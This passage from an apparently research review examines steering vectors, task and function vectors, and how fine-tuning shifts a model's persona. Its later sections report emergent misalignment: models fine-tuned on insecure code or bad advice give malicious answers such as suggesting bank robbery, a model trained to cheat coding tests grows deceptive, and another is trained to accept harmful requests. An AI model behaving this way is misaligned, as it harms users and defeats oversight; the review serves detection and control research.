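To test whether traits scale with steering strength, *PERSONA* turns a standard personality questionnaire into scenarios and has a judge model rate the steered model's responses. For most traits, the correlation between steering strength and score was above 0.9. *PERSONA* presents this as strong evidence of linearity, but over such a narrow range of strengths, the correlation can be high even if the relationship isn't linear. For example, the scores for carelessness hardly change between strengths of −1 and 0, jump at 1 and then level off, yet their correlation with strength is 0.93. The results do support the weaker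 claim that adding more of the vector usually strengthens the trait.

Adding and subtracting trait vectors had the expected effects in the combinations tested. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high while lowering agreeableness, so the two traits can be changed separately.

Such arithmetic is cleanest when the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). If two unit vectors have a cosine of $c$, steering at strength $\alpha$ along one changes the projection onto the other by $\alpha c$. Some vectors in *PERSONA* clearly overlap, although the paper describes them as approximately orthogonal. Vectors for opposite ends of a dimension have strongly negative cosines, as expected, but those for "nervous" and "careless" have a positive one. The paper suggests that this reflects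 texts in which anxious people pay less attention. If the two vectors had a cosine of 0.3, steering towards nervousness at strength 2 would also move the model 0.6 units towards carelessness.

*PERSONA* reports that such side effects stay predictable. A developer can correct for them, so the arithmetic remains useful even though the traits aren't independent. Small cosines wouldn't be much evidence about personality either, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

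### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*PERSONA* compares steering with other methods on PersonalityBench, a separate benchmark with about 90 questions per trait. These results are for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and each score is the sum of the ratings for the two ends of a dimension.

| Dimension | One-adjective prompt | Detailed trait prompt | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
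| Agreeableness | 9.72 | 9.68 | 9.69 | 9.87 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.24 | 9.24 | 9.26 | 9.23 |
| Extraversion | 9.50 | 9.46 | 9.45 | 9.86 |
| Neuroticism | 7.18 | 9.54 | 9.79 | 9.42 |
| Openness | 6.31 | 9.21 | 9.81 | 9.66 |
| Average | 8.39 | 9.43 | 9.60 | 9.61 |

Steering scores almost the same as fine-tuning, at 9.60 against 9.61. A detailed prompt, in which the model writes its own description of the trait, scores 9.43, so all three methods are close to what looks like the top of the scale. Prompting with a single adjective does as well as steering on three of the five dimensions, and its low average comes entirely from neuroticism and openness. *PERSONA* calls fine-tuning an upper bound, although steering beats it on three dimensions. Fine-tuning's scores varied less, with an average variance of 0.49 against 0.74 for steering.

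These scores measure how strongly a trait appears, so a reply can score high on nervousness without answering the question. *PERSONA* tests usefulness in a separate experiment, where the model adapts its personality to each situation. Before replying, the model reads a character description and the latest events and predicts how strongly each trait should appear. The system then adds the trait vectors in those amounts. In one scenario, a food truck owner with a growing queue is invited to join an association. The unsteered model politely considers the offer, while the steered model sounds overwhelmed, which fits the scenario.

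Steered replies beat unsteered ones in 73 to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. Some of this advantage may come from a preliminary analysis of the situation, which the unsteered model did not have. A fairer comparison would include the result of that analysis as text in the unsteered model's prompt. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed, but this is weak evidence about the side effects of steering because the system predicted steering strengths close to zero for those questions.

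### Steering works better for traits than for people

The trait results may not extend to complete characters. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared methods across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They extracted each vector from 200 examples at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies from 0 to 100. They planned to compare prompting, steering and fine-tuning, but they give scores only for the first two. For four of their five types of behaviour, the average trait scores were:

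| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate or vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

For the fifth type, style and formatting, steering reliably produced double spacing but often did worse than a prompt at making the model write in capital letters.

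Steering roughly matches prompting for personality traits, as in *PERSONA*, but falls far behind it for public figures. Bas and Novak attribute this to the difference between dispositions and knowledge. A vector can make a model more anxious in any reply, but imitating Marie Curie also requires knowledge of her life, and they argue that adding a vector doesn't activate that knowledge unless the context already has.

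The pattern is plausible, but other results in the paper partly conflict with it. Across steering strengths from 1 to 20, archetypes and style cues reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking in the table. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, though the choice of strength could account for some of it. The most reliable result is that public figures did worst, since it appears in both analyses.

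Steered responses were much lower in quality than prompted ones. Averaged over all behaviours, relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for prompted GPT-4.1. Coherence was 49.3, against about 88 for the prompted models. As steering became stronger, trait scores rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A weaker vector, or one added at a better layer, might have reduced quality less, since Bas and Novak used one layer throughout. In *PERSONA*, a vector for carelessness was almost useless when added at the wrong layer.

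Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the trait score under steering. The number of examples did matter for the vegan persona, however, as vectors built from larger datasets could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed.

The two papers also report different results for undesirable traits. Bas and Novak found hallucination and power-seeking among the easiest behaviours to steer, with steering scoring more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination. In *PERSONA*, steering hardly changed self-interest. The two studies used different models and ranges of steering strength, so neither result shows how well safety training protects a model from steering in general.

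The weak results for public figures are compatible with Qwen's convincing portrayal of an economist from São Paulo. In the economist experiment, the system prompt specified the occupation, and steering along the Assistant Axis mainly changed whether Qwen still called itself an AI. A vector for Marie Curie also had to specify whom the model should portray.

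## Experiments that replace the prompt with a vector

The strictest test of a summary vector is to delete text from the prompt and see whether the vector can replace it. Researchers first ran this test on simple word tasks rather than personas, because a task like naming a country's capital has a right answer.

By the criterion in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), the vector succeeds if accuracy comes close to the accuracy with examples and exceeds the accuracy without them. One can express this as the share of the gap that the vector closes:

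$$R = \frac{A_{\text{vector}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{examples}} - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

A vector that doesn't help scores 0, and one that fully replaces the examples scores 1.

### Task vectors

A model given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" answers "Yellow". *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tests whether the model condenses the examples into one vector at the final arrow and then applies that vector to "Corn".

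1. The model reads the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →". The dummy keeps information about the real query out of the vector.
2. At a chosen layer, the researchers record the activation at the last arrow. This is the task vector.
3. They give the model only "Corn →" and replace the arrow's activation at the same layer with the task vector.
4. The remaining layers compute an answer from "Corn" and the vector.

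Across 18 tasks and several models, replacing the examples in the prompt with a vector kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models had with the examples. With neither examples nor vector, accuracy was 10 to 20%. The vector worked best at a layer near the middle of the model.

The vector could also override examples that were still in the prompt. When the examples showed how to pick the last item in a list but the vector came from prompts showing how to pick the first, LLaMA 7B gave the first item 78% of the time.

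Every answer in these experiments was a single token, predicted at the same position that received the vector. The experiments therefore did not test whether the vector's influence lasts through a longer reply.

### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of a model that carry information about the task. Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which independently move information between positions. The researchers gave models examples with shuffled answers, which obscured the task. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average over examples with correct answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

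In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten heads with the largest average effect. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of those heads' mean outputs at the last token:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the mean output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$. They added this vector to the last prompt token's activation about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows accuracy averaged over six tasks, counting only queries that the model could answer with ten examples.

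| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The function vector works better with shuffled examples, probably because they still show what an answer should look like. So a prompt also conveys the answer's format, which the function vector supplies less reliably.

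Adding the last token's mean activation instead of the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples to only 9.5%. Hendel and colleagues got much better results with a similar activation, but they replaced the existing activation rather than adding to it. Adding a raw mean roughly doubles what the two activations share, which may push the model into an unusual state. This is only a partial explanation, because the tasks and layers also differed.

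*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* later compared task vectors and function vectors on Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks. Averaged over five models, accuracy was 12.5% with no examples, 90.8% with fifteen, 75.8% with task vectors and 48.2% with function vectors. Task vectors therefore recovered 81% of the accuracy gain from fifteen examples, and function vectors 46%.

### Which tasks fail

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that experiments replacing the prompt with a vector have mostly used tasks that are easy to infer from examples and need only one token of output. Harder tasks show more of the method's limits.

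*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) extracted task vectors from Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors worked better when they were extracted after the model had seen more examples. The other two tasks required counting the colours or fruits in a short list. The models learned to count from the examples, but the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy, even after 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may need intermediate results that the model doesn't condense into a single position.

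They also tested longer answers, such as the antonyms of three words in a row. The vector's effect often faded from one word to the next. When each word called for a different task, the vector triggered only the first task. The model formed representations of later tasks at the commas just before the corresponding answers, but replacing the activations at those commas alone didn't seem to restore the later tasks fully.

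A simple classifier could identify the task from the activations at almost any token after the first complete example, but activations could generally replace the examples only when they came from the token just before an answer. This is discouraging for personas, because a reply in character may run to hundreds of tokens, and the model may rebuild the relevant part of the character as it goes.

A different failure appears when a task has to work in both directions. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single example blended from all the originals. In a simplified model with linear attention, one example with input $x_0$ and output $y_0$ allows only the mapping

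$$W = y_0 x_0^{\top},$$

up to a scaling factor. Every output of $W$ is a multiple of $y_0$. Suppose the task is to swap $x$ and $y$, so that $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Both must then be multiples of $y_0$, which means $y = cx$ for some number $c$. It follows that $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. Such a mapping can copy its input or reverse its sign, but it can't swap two unrelated things.

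The prediction held for letter tasks in LLaMA 7B. Task vectors gave an accuracy of 0.91 for turning lower case into upper case and 0.99 for the reverse. When a prompt mixed both directions, their accuracy fell to 0.55, about chance, while ordinary examples still gave 1.00. Accuracy with task vectors remained high for copying, at 0.98. The evidence from translation is less clear because mixing English and French also reduced accuracy with ordinary examples, to 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the vector.

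A character who is gentle with pupils and harsh with officials also has to respond in opposite ways to different inputs. It is unknown whether the limit applies to such a character, because real models have nonlinear layers that could turn one vector into different behaviour toward different people.

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) appears to contradict the work on task vectors. Replacing the activation at one position never switched Llama-3.2-3B from one task to another, at any of its 28 layers. Replacing the activations of all the example answers together succeeded up to 96% of the time for the best pair of tasks, but the average over 56 pairs was only 16.7%.

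But Cheng and Zhang replaced the last token of the examples or the first token of the query, not the token just before the answer, and they left the other examples in the prompt. Accuracy remained at 100% when they set the last example token's activation to zero, so the model could evidently get the same information elsewhere. Their experiment is therefore a poor test of whether a vector can replace all the positions that carry this information.

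Their results on format are more worrying for anyone who wants a vector for an abstract rule. Transfer was 0% between the task of writing a word in capitals and the same task with a full stop added at the end. The activations they moved seem to represent the form of the answer at least as much as the operation.

### Factual relations in 73 dimensions

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, asked how much of an activation the model needs to carry out a task. They gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a factual relation, such as country to capital, and then a new query. They also made a corrupted prompt that kept the query and format but broke the relation, for example by shuffling the answers.

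To find the relevant directions, they computed how the activations at layer 30 varied with the target labels and kept enough directions to cover 98% of that shared variation. This took 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. If $P$ is the matrix that projects onto these directions, the intervention is

$$h \leftarrow h_{\text{corrupted}} + P\,(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}).$$

Accuracy was 40.0% with the corrupted prompt and 66.0% with the clean one. Transferring 73 dimensions raised it to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap, while transferring the other 4,023 left it at 40.0%. Size alone can't explain the effect, because in a related test of switching the model to another relation, the learned directions succeeded 58.8% of the time and random directions 2.3%.

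However, the directions may encode the answer rather than the relation. The clean and corrupted prompts contain the same query, and layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, so the clean activation may already represent "Paris", not just "give the capital". Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query to rule this out.

The number of dimensions supports the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues used 34 relations, so labels that recorded only the relation could yield at most 34 directions. A subspace of 73 dimensions must therefore reflect finer distinctions, presumably between answers. The relation-switching test is ambiguous in the same way if the activation taken from the other relation already contains that relation's answer.

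The corrupted examples also stay in the prompt, so the method repairs a damaged context rather than replacing a missing one. Even a perfect result would not carry over easily to personas, because a relation pairs each entity with one short answer, while a persona affects word choice, opinions and claimed identity throughout a reply, usually with many acceptable answers.

### Predicting a persona's effect

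Xu ran the replacement test on personas. His four prompts, described in the section on extraction, change the persona, the task, both or neither. From three of them he predicts the activation under the fourth:

$$\hat h_{XY} = h_{BB} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y = h_{XB} + h_{BY} - h_{BB}.$$

The prediction equals the true activation $h_{XY}$ if the persona and task effects add. Xu first kept the full persona-and-task prompt, substituted the prediction at one position and one layer, and measured the KL divergence from the unmodified model over ten tokens of the reply.

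The first set of prompts combined four personas (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) with three tasks, such as writing a haiku about Monday mornings. These are the median KL values for Gemma-2-2B:

| Position of the substitution | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 |
| First reply token | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| Second reply token | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.060 |

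Xu treats values below about 0.1 as showing almost no change. Two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, had similarly low values in their early layers. The pattern also held in Gemma and the smaller Qwen model in tests that combined six tasks with eight longer personas, such as an engineer who avoids single points of failure.

These low values don't show that the vector carries the persona. At layer 6, the last token may have collected so little information about the persona that even a poor prediction would be close to the true activation. The persona text is also still in the prompt, and later layers can attend to it again. Inserting the baseline activation $h_{BB}$ instead would be a good check. If the KL divergence were still low, the accuracy of the additive prediction would have little effect on it.

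Xu's test of longer replies is close to such a check. For each persona, he listed words taken mostly from its description, such as "redundancy" for the engineer and "symptoms" for the doctor. He counted how many of 24 replies, each 80 tokens long, contained at least one of these words.

| Condition | Replies with a persona word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, untouched | 66.7% |
| Full prompt, predicted activation inserted | 58.3% |
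| Full prompt, persona effect subtracted | 62.5% |
| No persona text | 4.2% |

Subtracting $\Delta_X$ at the last prompt token removed the persona's vocabulary from only one reply out of 24. Inserting the prediction, which is supposed to preserve the persona, removed the vocabulary from two. A difference of one reply is noise, but the test provides no evidence that the vocabulary depends on this activation. It clearly depends on the persona text, which the model can attend to while it writes.

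### Removing the persona text

For the replacement test, Xu removed the long persona description, leaving the prompt "As a thoughtful person" followed by the task. He then inserted a vector at the last prompt token and compared the model's behaviour with its behaviour under the full description. The medians cover 24 combinations of persona and task, apparently all in Gemma-2-2B.

| Vector inserted | KL divergence from the target | Share of the gap closed |
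|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 | – |
| Predicted activation, layer 14 | 2.84 | 7% |
| True activation, layer 14 | 2.64 | 13% |
| Predicted activations, 3 layers from 10 to 14 | 2.81 | 8% |
| Predicted activations, 5 layers from 10 to 18 | 2.82 | 8% |
| Predicted activations, 7 layers from 10 to 22 | 3.04 | under 1% |
| Predicted activations, 9 layers from 6 to 22 | 3.01 | 1% |

The true activation is the one the model computes under the full persona prompt, so errors in the additive prediction explain only a small part of the failure. Inserting predictions at more layers didn't help, and doing so at seven or nine layers was nearly as bad as inserting nothing. Xu suggests that fixing the activations at so many layers keeps the model from developing the persona information further from layer to layer.

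The improvement is roughly the size expected if the vector corrected only the first of the ten measured tokens, which is the only one its position directly predicts. If each token contributed equally to the KL divergence, correcting the first completely and the rest not at all would close 10% of the gap. The observed values are 7% and 13%. This comparison is rough because the tokens are unlikely to contribute equally, and a vector at layer 14 can have some effect on later tokens.

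Hendel and colleagues' models had to produce one token, while Xu's had to match a probability distribution over ten tokens. This difference helps explain why Hendel and colleagues succeeded where Xu failed. Li and colleagues saw the effect of a task vector fade over three words.

The result comes from a narrow setting. Xu worked alone, his largest model had 3 billion parameters, and he replaced only one position. A larger model might gather more of the persona at that position. The remaining prompt also names a competing persona that later tokens can attend to, so an empty prompt might interfere less with the vector. These limits don't make the opposite conclusion likely, but they leave open how much of the failure is specific to this setup.

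### Supplying the vector at every token

Adding a vector at every generated token is a different test. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference that a persona makes to the activation at reply token $t$, with the same task and the same preceding words:

$$\delta_t = h_t^{\text{with persona}} - h_t^{\text{without persona}}.$$

A vector inserted only at the last prompt token supplies this difference once, and later tokens can use it only by attending back to that position. If a researcher instead adds a constant vector $v$ at every token, the model doesn't have to carry the persona forward. This will work well if $\delta_t$ is close to $v$ throughout the reply, even if inserting the end-of-context activation alone would have failed.

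That is more likely for a disposition such as cheerfulness than for Marie Curie's biography, which calls for different facts at different moments.

Todd and colleagues ran a similar test on word tasks. They put a word into ordinary text, such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", and added the antonym vector at the last prompt token and at each of the next five generated tokens. In GPT-J, the share of continuations containing the right antonym rose from 0.3% to 67.7%. So a function vector can work outside the format it was extracted from. But the continuations were very short and only had to contain one correct word, so the test doesn't show that a constant vector can keep a model in character over several paragraphs.

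The previous section's comparisons between steering and prompting are also partial tests of whether a vector can replace a prompt, because the steered model had no persona prompt. Steering matched detailed prompts on personality traits but did much worse on public figures. However, a trait score only measures how anxious or outgoing a reply is, for example. Two very different replies can get the same score, so the KL divergence between the steered and prompted models could still be large.

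### Where the persona words enter the computation

If replies in character depend on attention to the persona text, what the model has stored there matters. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) studied this in two small Llama models and a small Qwen model. They told the models to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU as one of 16 kinds of student, such as a "good student", a "dumb student" or an "Asian student". The prompts for different identities differed by only one token.

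The identities barely changed the answers. On average, the probability the model gave the correct option was only 0.0027 lower under identities with negative attributes than under those with positive ones. Poonia and Jain then took pairs of identities and selected questions that the model got right under the first and wrong under the second. They ran the model on the second prompt while replacing parts of its computation with the corresponding parts from its run on the first.

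In Llama 3.2 1B, the multi-layer perceptrons in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effect. Replacing the first perceptron's output at the identity token alone worked nearly as well as replacing it at every position. Replacing the perceptron output at that token in later layers had little effect. Poonia and Jain conclude that early layers turn the identity word into a richer representation, which attention in the middle layers then uses.

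This agrees with Xu's account, in which the persona influences the reply through attention to the persona text. The test is limited, though, because the answers were single letters, the identities were single words, and a tiny change could flip the answers to the selected questions.

It also shows a trivial case where one vector nearly replaces a persona. When two prompts differ in one word, their inputs differ in one vector, which causes all the other differences. If that vector is placed at the word's own position, every later token can attend to it at every layer. This is not possible with a vector placed at the last prompt token in the middle of the network.

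### Learning the vectors instead

The vectors so far have come from activations that the model computed for some other text. Learned compression instead trains vectors to produce the desired output, usually without changing the model's weights. Prompt tuning (2021) adds artificial tokens to the input, each with a trained vector in place of a word. Prefix tuning (2021) trains keys and values that attention reads at every layer. The gist token method (2023) trains the model itself to compress a prompt into the keys and values of a few special tokens.

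Keys and values that come from training have one known restriction. If $s_i$ is the match between a query and the key of token $i$, attention gives that token the weight

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j} + \sum_k e^{s_k'}},$$

where the second sum covers the added keys. Adding keys makes the denominator larger, but the ratio $a_i / a_j = e^{s_i - s_j}$ stays the same. Within one layer, a prefix can therefore draw attention away from the user's message, but it can't change which of two words in that message gets more attention.

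*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* presents this as a weakness. It matters less when the prefix replaces a persona prompt, because the prompt also consists of extra keys and values placed before the user's message and so has the same restriction. A prefix with as many positions as the persona prompt could reproduce the prompt's part of the KV cache exactly. It is still an open question how much shorter the prefix can be.

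For word tasks, two vectors may be enough. The method in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* adds one trained vector to the final prompt token and the words that introduce the answer, and another to most of the remaining prompt tokens. Both enter at the input, so every layer can work with them and later tokens can attend to their effects throughout the prompt. These are the average accuracies for five language models on Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks:

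| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 12.5% |
| Fifteen examples | 90.8% |
| Task vector from activations | 75.8% |
| Prefix tuning | 63.9% |
| Prompt tuning, best placement | 83.9% |
| Two trained vectors | 91.5% |

A single trained vector shared by all the tokens did 27.5 to 43.7 points worse, depending on the task. According to the paper, this is because the tokens that produce the answer and the tokens that provide the context need changes in nearly perpendicular directions, so no single vector can supply both.

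The comparison with fifteen examples isn't quite fair, because training used up to 256 labelled examples per task. Some of the gain also comes from teaching the model how to answer. In tests with images, the right answer often ranked first among the possible answers before training, but the model rarely generated it. The vector on the final tokens mainly fixed this.

The two vectors take little compute to use. In a model that answers questions about images, 32 examples filled 3,717 tokens and delayed the first token of the answer by 5.9 seconds. With the two vectors, the prompt had 128 tokens and the delay was 0.1 seconds, the same as with no examples. Replacing a text prompt for a persona would save far less, because the prompt is much shorter than 32 images and software can reuse its KV cache across conversations.

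Training is the larger drawback. It requires access to the model's weights and enough memory to compute gradients through the whole network, and each new task requires its own pair of vectors. A developer can change one trait in a persona prompt by editing a sentence, but would have to retrain a learned summary to make the same change.

Researchers could look for a compact summary of a persona by training vectors to match the model's next-token probabilities under the full prompt, using long replies to varied questions. They could then measure how the KL divergence falls as they allow more vectors. If two vectors can reproduce the lighthouse keeper persona, a compact summary of it exists, but the model may never form that summary by itself. The same caveat applies to trained steering vectors.

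## Evidence from fine-tuning: how training moves the persona

A fine-tuned persona has no prompt that researchers could delete and replace with a vector. Instead, they can run the model before and after training on the same text $x$ and subtract the activations:

$$\delta(x) = h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x).$$

If $\delta(x)$ were nearly the same for every text, one vector could stand for the whole training run. Adding it to the original model would produce the new persona, and subtracting it from the trained model would remove that persona. A vector can still be useful for detecting or controlling a trained persona even if $\delta(x)$ varies more than this between texts.

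### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found the same effect after training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

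This became the standard test case because such narrow training has such a broad effect. Insecure code and bank robbery have little in common except the kind of character who might recommend both, so a persona is a natural explanation. The experiment is also convenient because it needs only a short training run, and good advice on the same topics serves as a control.

Reinforcement learning results also support this explanation. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number per reply, which conveys far less than a full example of bad advice, so the model probably already had some representation of the broader character. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT".

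Most of this evidence comes from synthetic data with deliberate errors. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed answers written by people, misalignment stayed below 1% as long as the model remained coherent.

### A toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to search GPT-4o for the features behind this behaviour (see the section on extraction). They call the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and also on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned replies in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

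The feature's average activation rose more in every misaligned model than in any of the aligned models tested. With only 5% bad training examples, activation rose substantially, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, a model trained to cheat on coding tests also scored 0% for misalignment, but the feature was more active than in a control model, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

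A developer could therefore use the feature as an early warning. However, Wang and colleagues found it by studying a behaviour they already knew about, after short training runs that changed little else. Its false-alarm rate during ordinary post-training is unknown.

The feature is also too coarse to describe how a particular training run changes a model. Adding it made GPT-4o recommend illegal actions more often but did not reduce its accuracy, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce accuracy. The fine-tuned models differed in their mix of bad behaviours, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixes. In models trained on obviously wrong advice, sarcasm features were more active and answers were more absurd. Training on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement instead.

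Wang and colleagues could also reverse most of the misalignment with little training. When they fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code with just 120 examples of secure code, misalignment fell to 0.1%. Using correct health advice instead reduced misalignment to 0.5%, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code. Training can therefore change a persona and a specific habit separately, and a vector for the persona might not capture the habit.

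### The assistant feature that training suppresses

Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens some features and weakens others. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. Many of them relate to answering questions or giving advice.

The feature that fell most is one OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature. It is also the most active of all two million features at the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's reply. In web text, it responds to instructional writing that resembles ChatGPT's usual tone. These findings are some of the clearest evidence that the end-of-context activation contains information about the default persona, and that fine-tuning can change that information.

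Restoring the feature reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, and less than 1% of replies were incoherent. But subtracting features of this kind from the original GPT-4o often did little to make it misaligned. Lu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Steering models away from the assistant end of their axis weakened the assistant identity but did not determine what replaced it.

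So bad-advice training seems at least to weaken the assistant and strengthen particular misaligned characters. OpenAI speculates that all persona training works this way, but the evidence covers only misaligned personas. The experiment also added the feature at every token, so it doesn't show that restoring the feature at the marker alone would be enough.

### One direction for several training runs

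In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method, computing a trait vector from a misaligned model's activations on misaligned and aligned replies. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned.

A vector from one training run can therefore counteract the effects of other runs. This is good evidence that the runs have something in common, but it doesn't show that they are interchangeable. Suppose two runs shift a model by $(5, 2)$ and $(5, -2)$. Removing the first coordinate removes most of both shifts, but the remainders, $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$, point in opposite directions. Soligo and colleagues also found separate vectors for specific kinds of misalignment, which is consistent with the differences Wang and colleagues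 observed between models.

In one kind of fine-tuning, a single direction describes the change exactly at the point where it enters the model. Turner and colleagues (2025) induced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, which changes one weight matrix by the product of two vectors, $\Delta W = b a^{\top}$. For an input $x$, the change in the matrix's output is

$$\Delta W x = (a \cdot x)\, b.$$

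A rank-1 adapter learns a single direction, $b$, and a rule for how much of it to add for each input. It can therefore add a lot for a request for advice and little for a request for a poem, which a constant steering vector can't do. Later layers also process the change differently in different contexts.

### Traces on unrelated text

The experiments so far compared models on questions likely to bring out the trained behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead used the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated documents. For each of the five positions, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations between the fine-tuned and original models. Five tokens provide almost no context, so a consistent difference must come mainly from the weights.

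To turn these differences into words, they inserted each one into a prompt made of repeated tokens and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the difference to its activations while it answered unrelated requests. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted tokens included "stocks" and "investments". When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks.

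Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, others a secret word, others harmful advice, and one a fondness for cats. An AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned. When given the activation results, it did more than twice as well at identifying the training's general purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

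However, readable averages can account for only a small part of what training changed. If $\bar\delta$ is the mean difference, its share of the total squared change is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta(x) \rVert^2}.$$

For example, if the differences are $(3, 9)$ for half of the texts and $(3, -9)$ for the other half, the mean is $(3, 0)$ and $\rho$ is $9/90$, or 10%. The mean would be easy to detect but would leave out 90% of the change.

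The traces also reflect the training data more clearly than the persona. For example, "stocks" shows what the advice was about but not that it was bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a related method that tries to cancel changes caused only by the training data's subject and prioritizes features that recur across several subjects.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Removing them made the fine-tuned models worse on their training data but better on unrelated data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces, though some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. A constant shift may be typical of training on thousands of similar examples. Post-training a chat model involves far more varied data, so a single vector may describe its effect much less well.

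### How far a trained behaviour spreads

Developers often fine-tune a model under a fixed system prompt, and the behaviour it learns may or may not appear under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues propose the Persona Hierarchy Model to explain why. In their account, a default persona influences behaviour in every context, and each prompt adds a local persona. The effects of training should therefore spread widely if it changes the default persona, but stay with the training prompt if it changes only the local one.

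In a small motivating experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests with no system prompt, which raised its acceptance rate from 0 to 100%. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests only partly reversed this change, lowering the rate to 26.2%. The original model refused them all under the same prompt.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and cheating on coding tests. They fine-tuned a separate model for each combination of base model, behaviour and system prompt, using 15 prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", several characters such as an angel and a cyborg, and a string of random characters.

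They defined the narrowness of a trained behaviour as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts:

$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}}) = B(s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} B(s).$$

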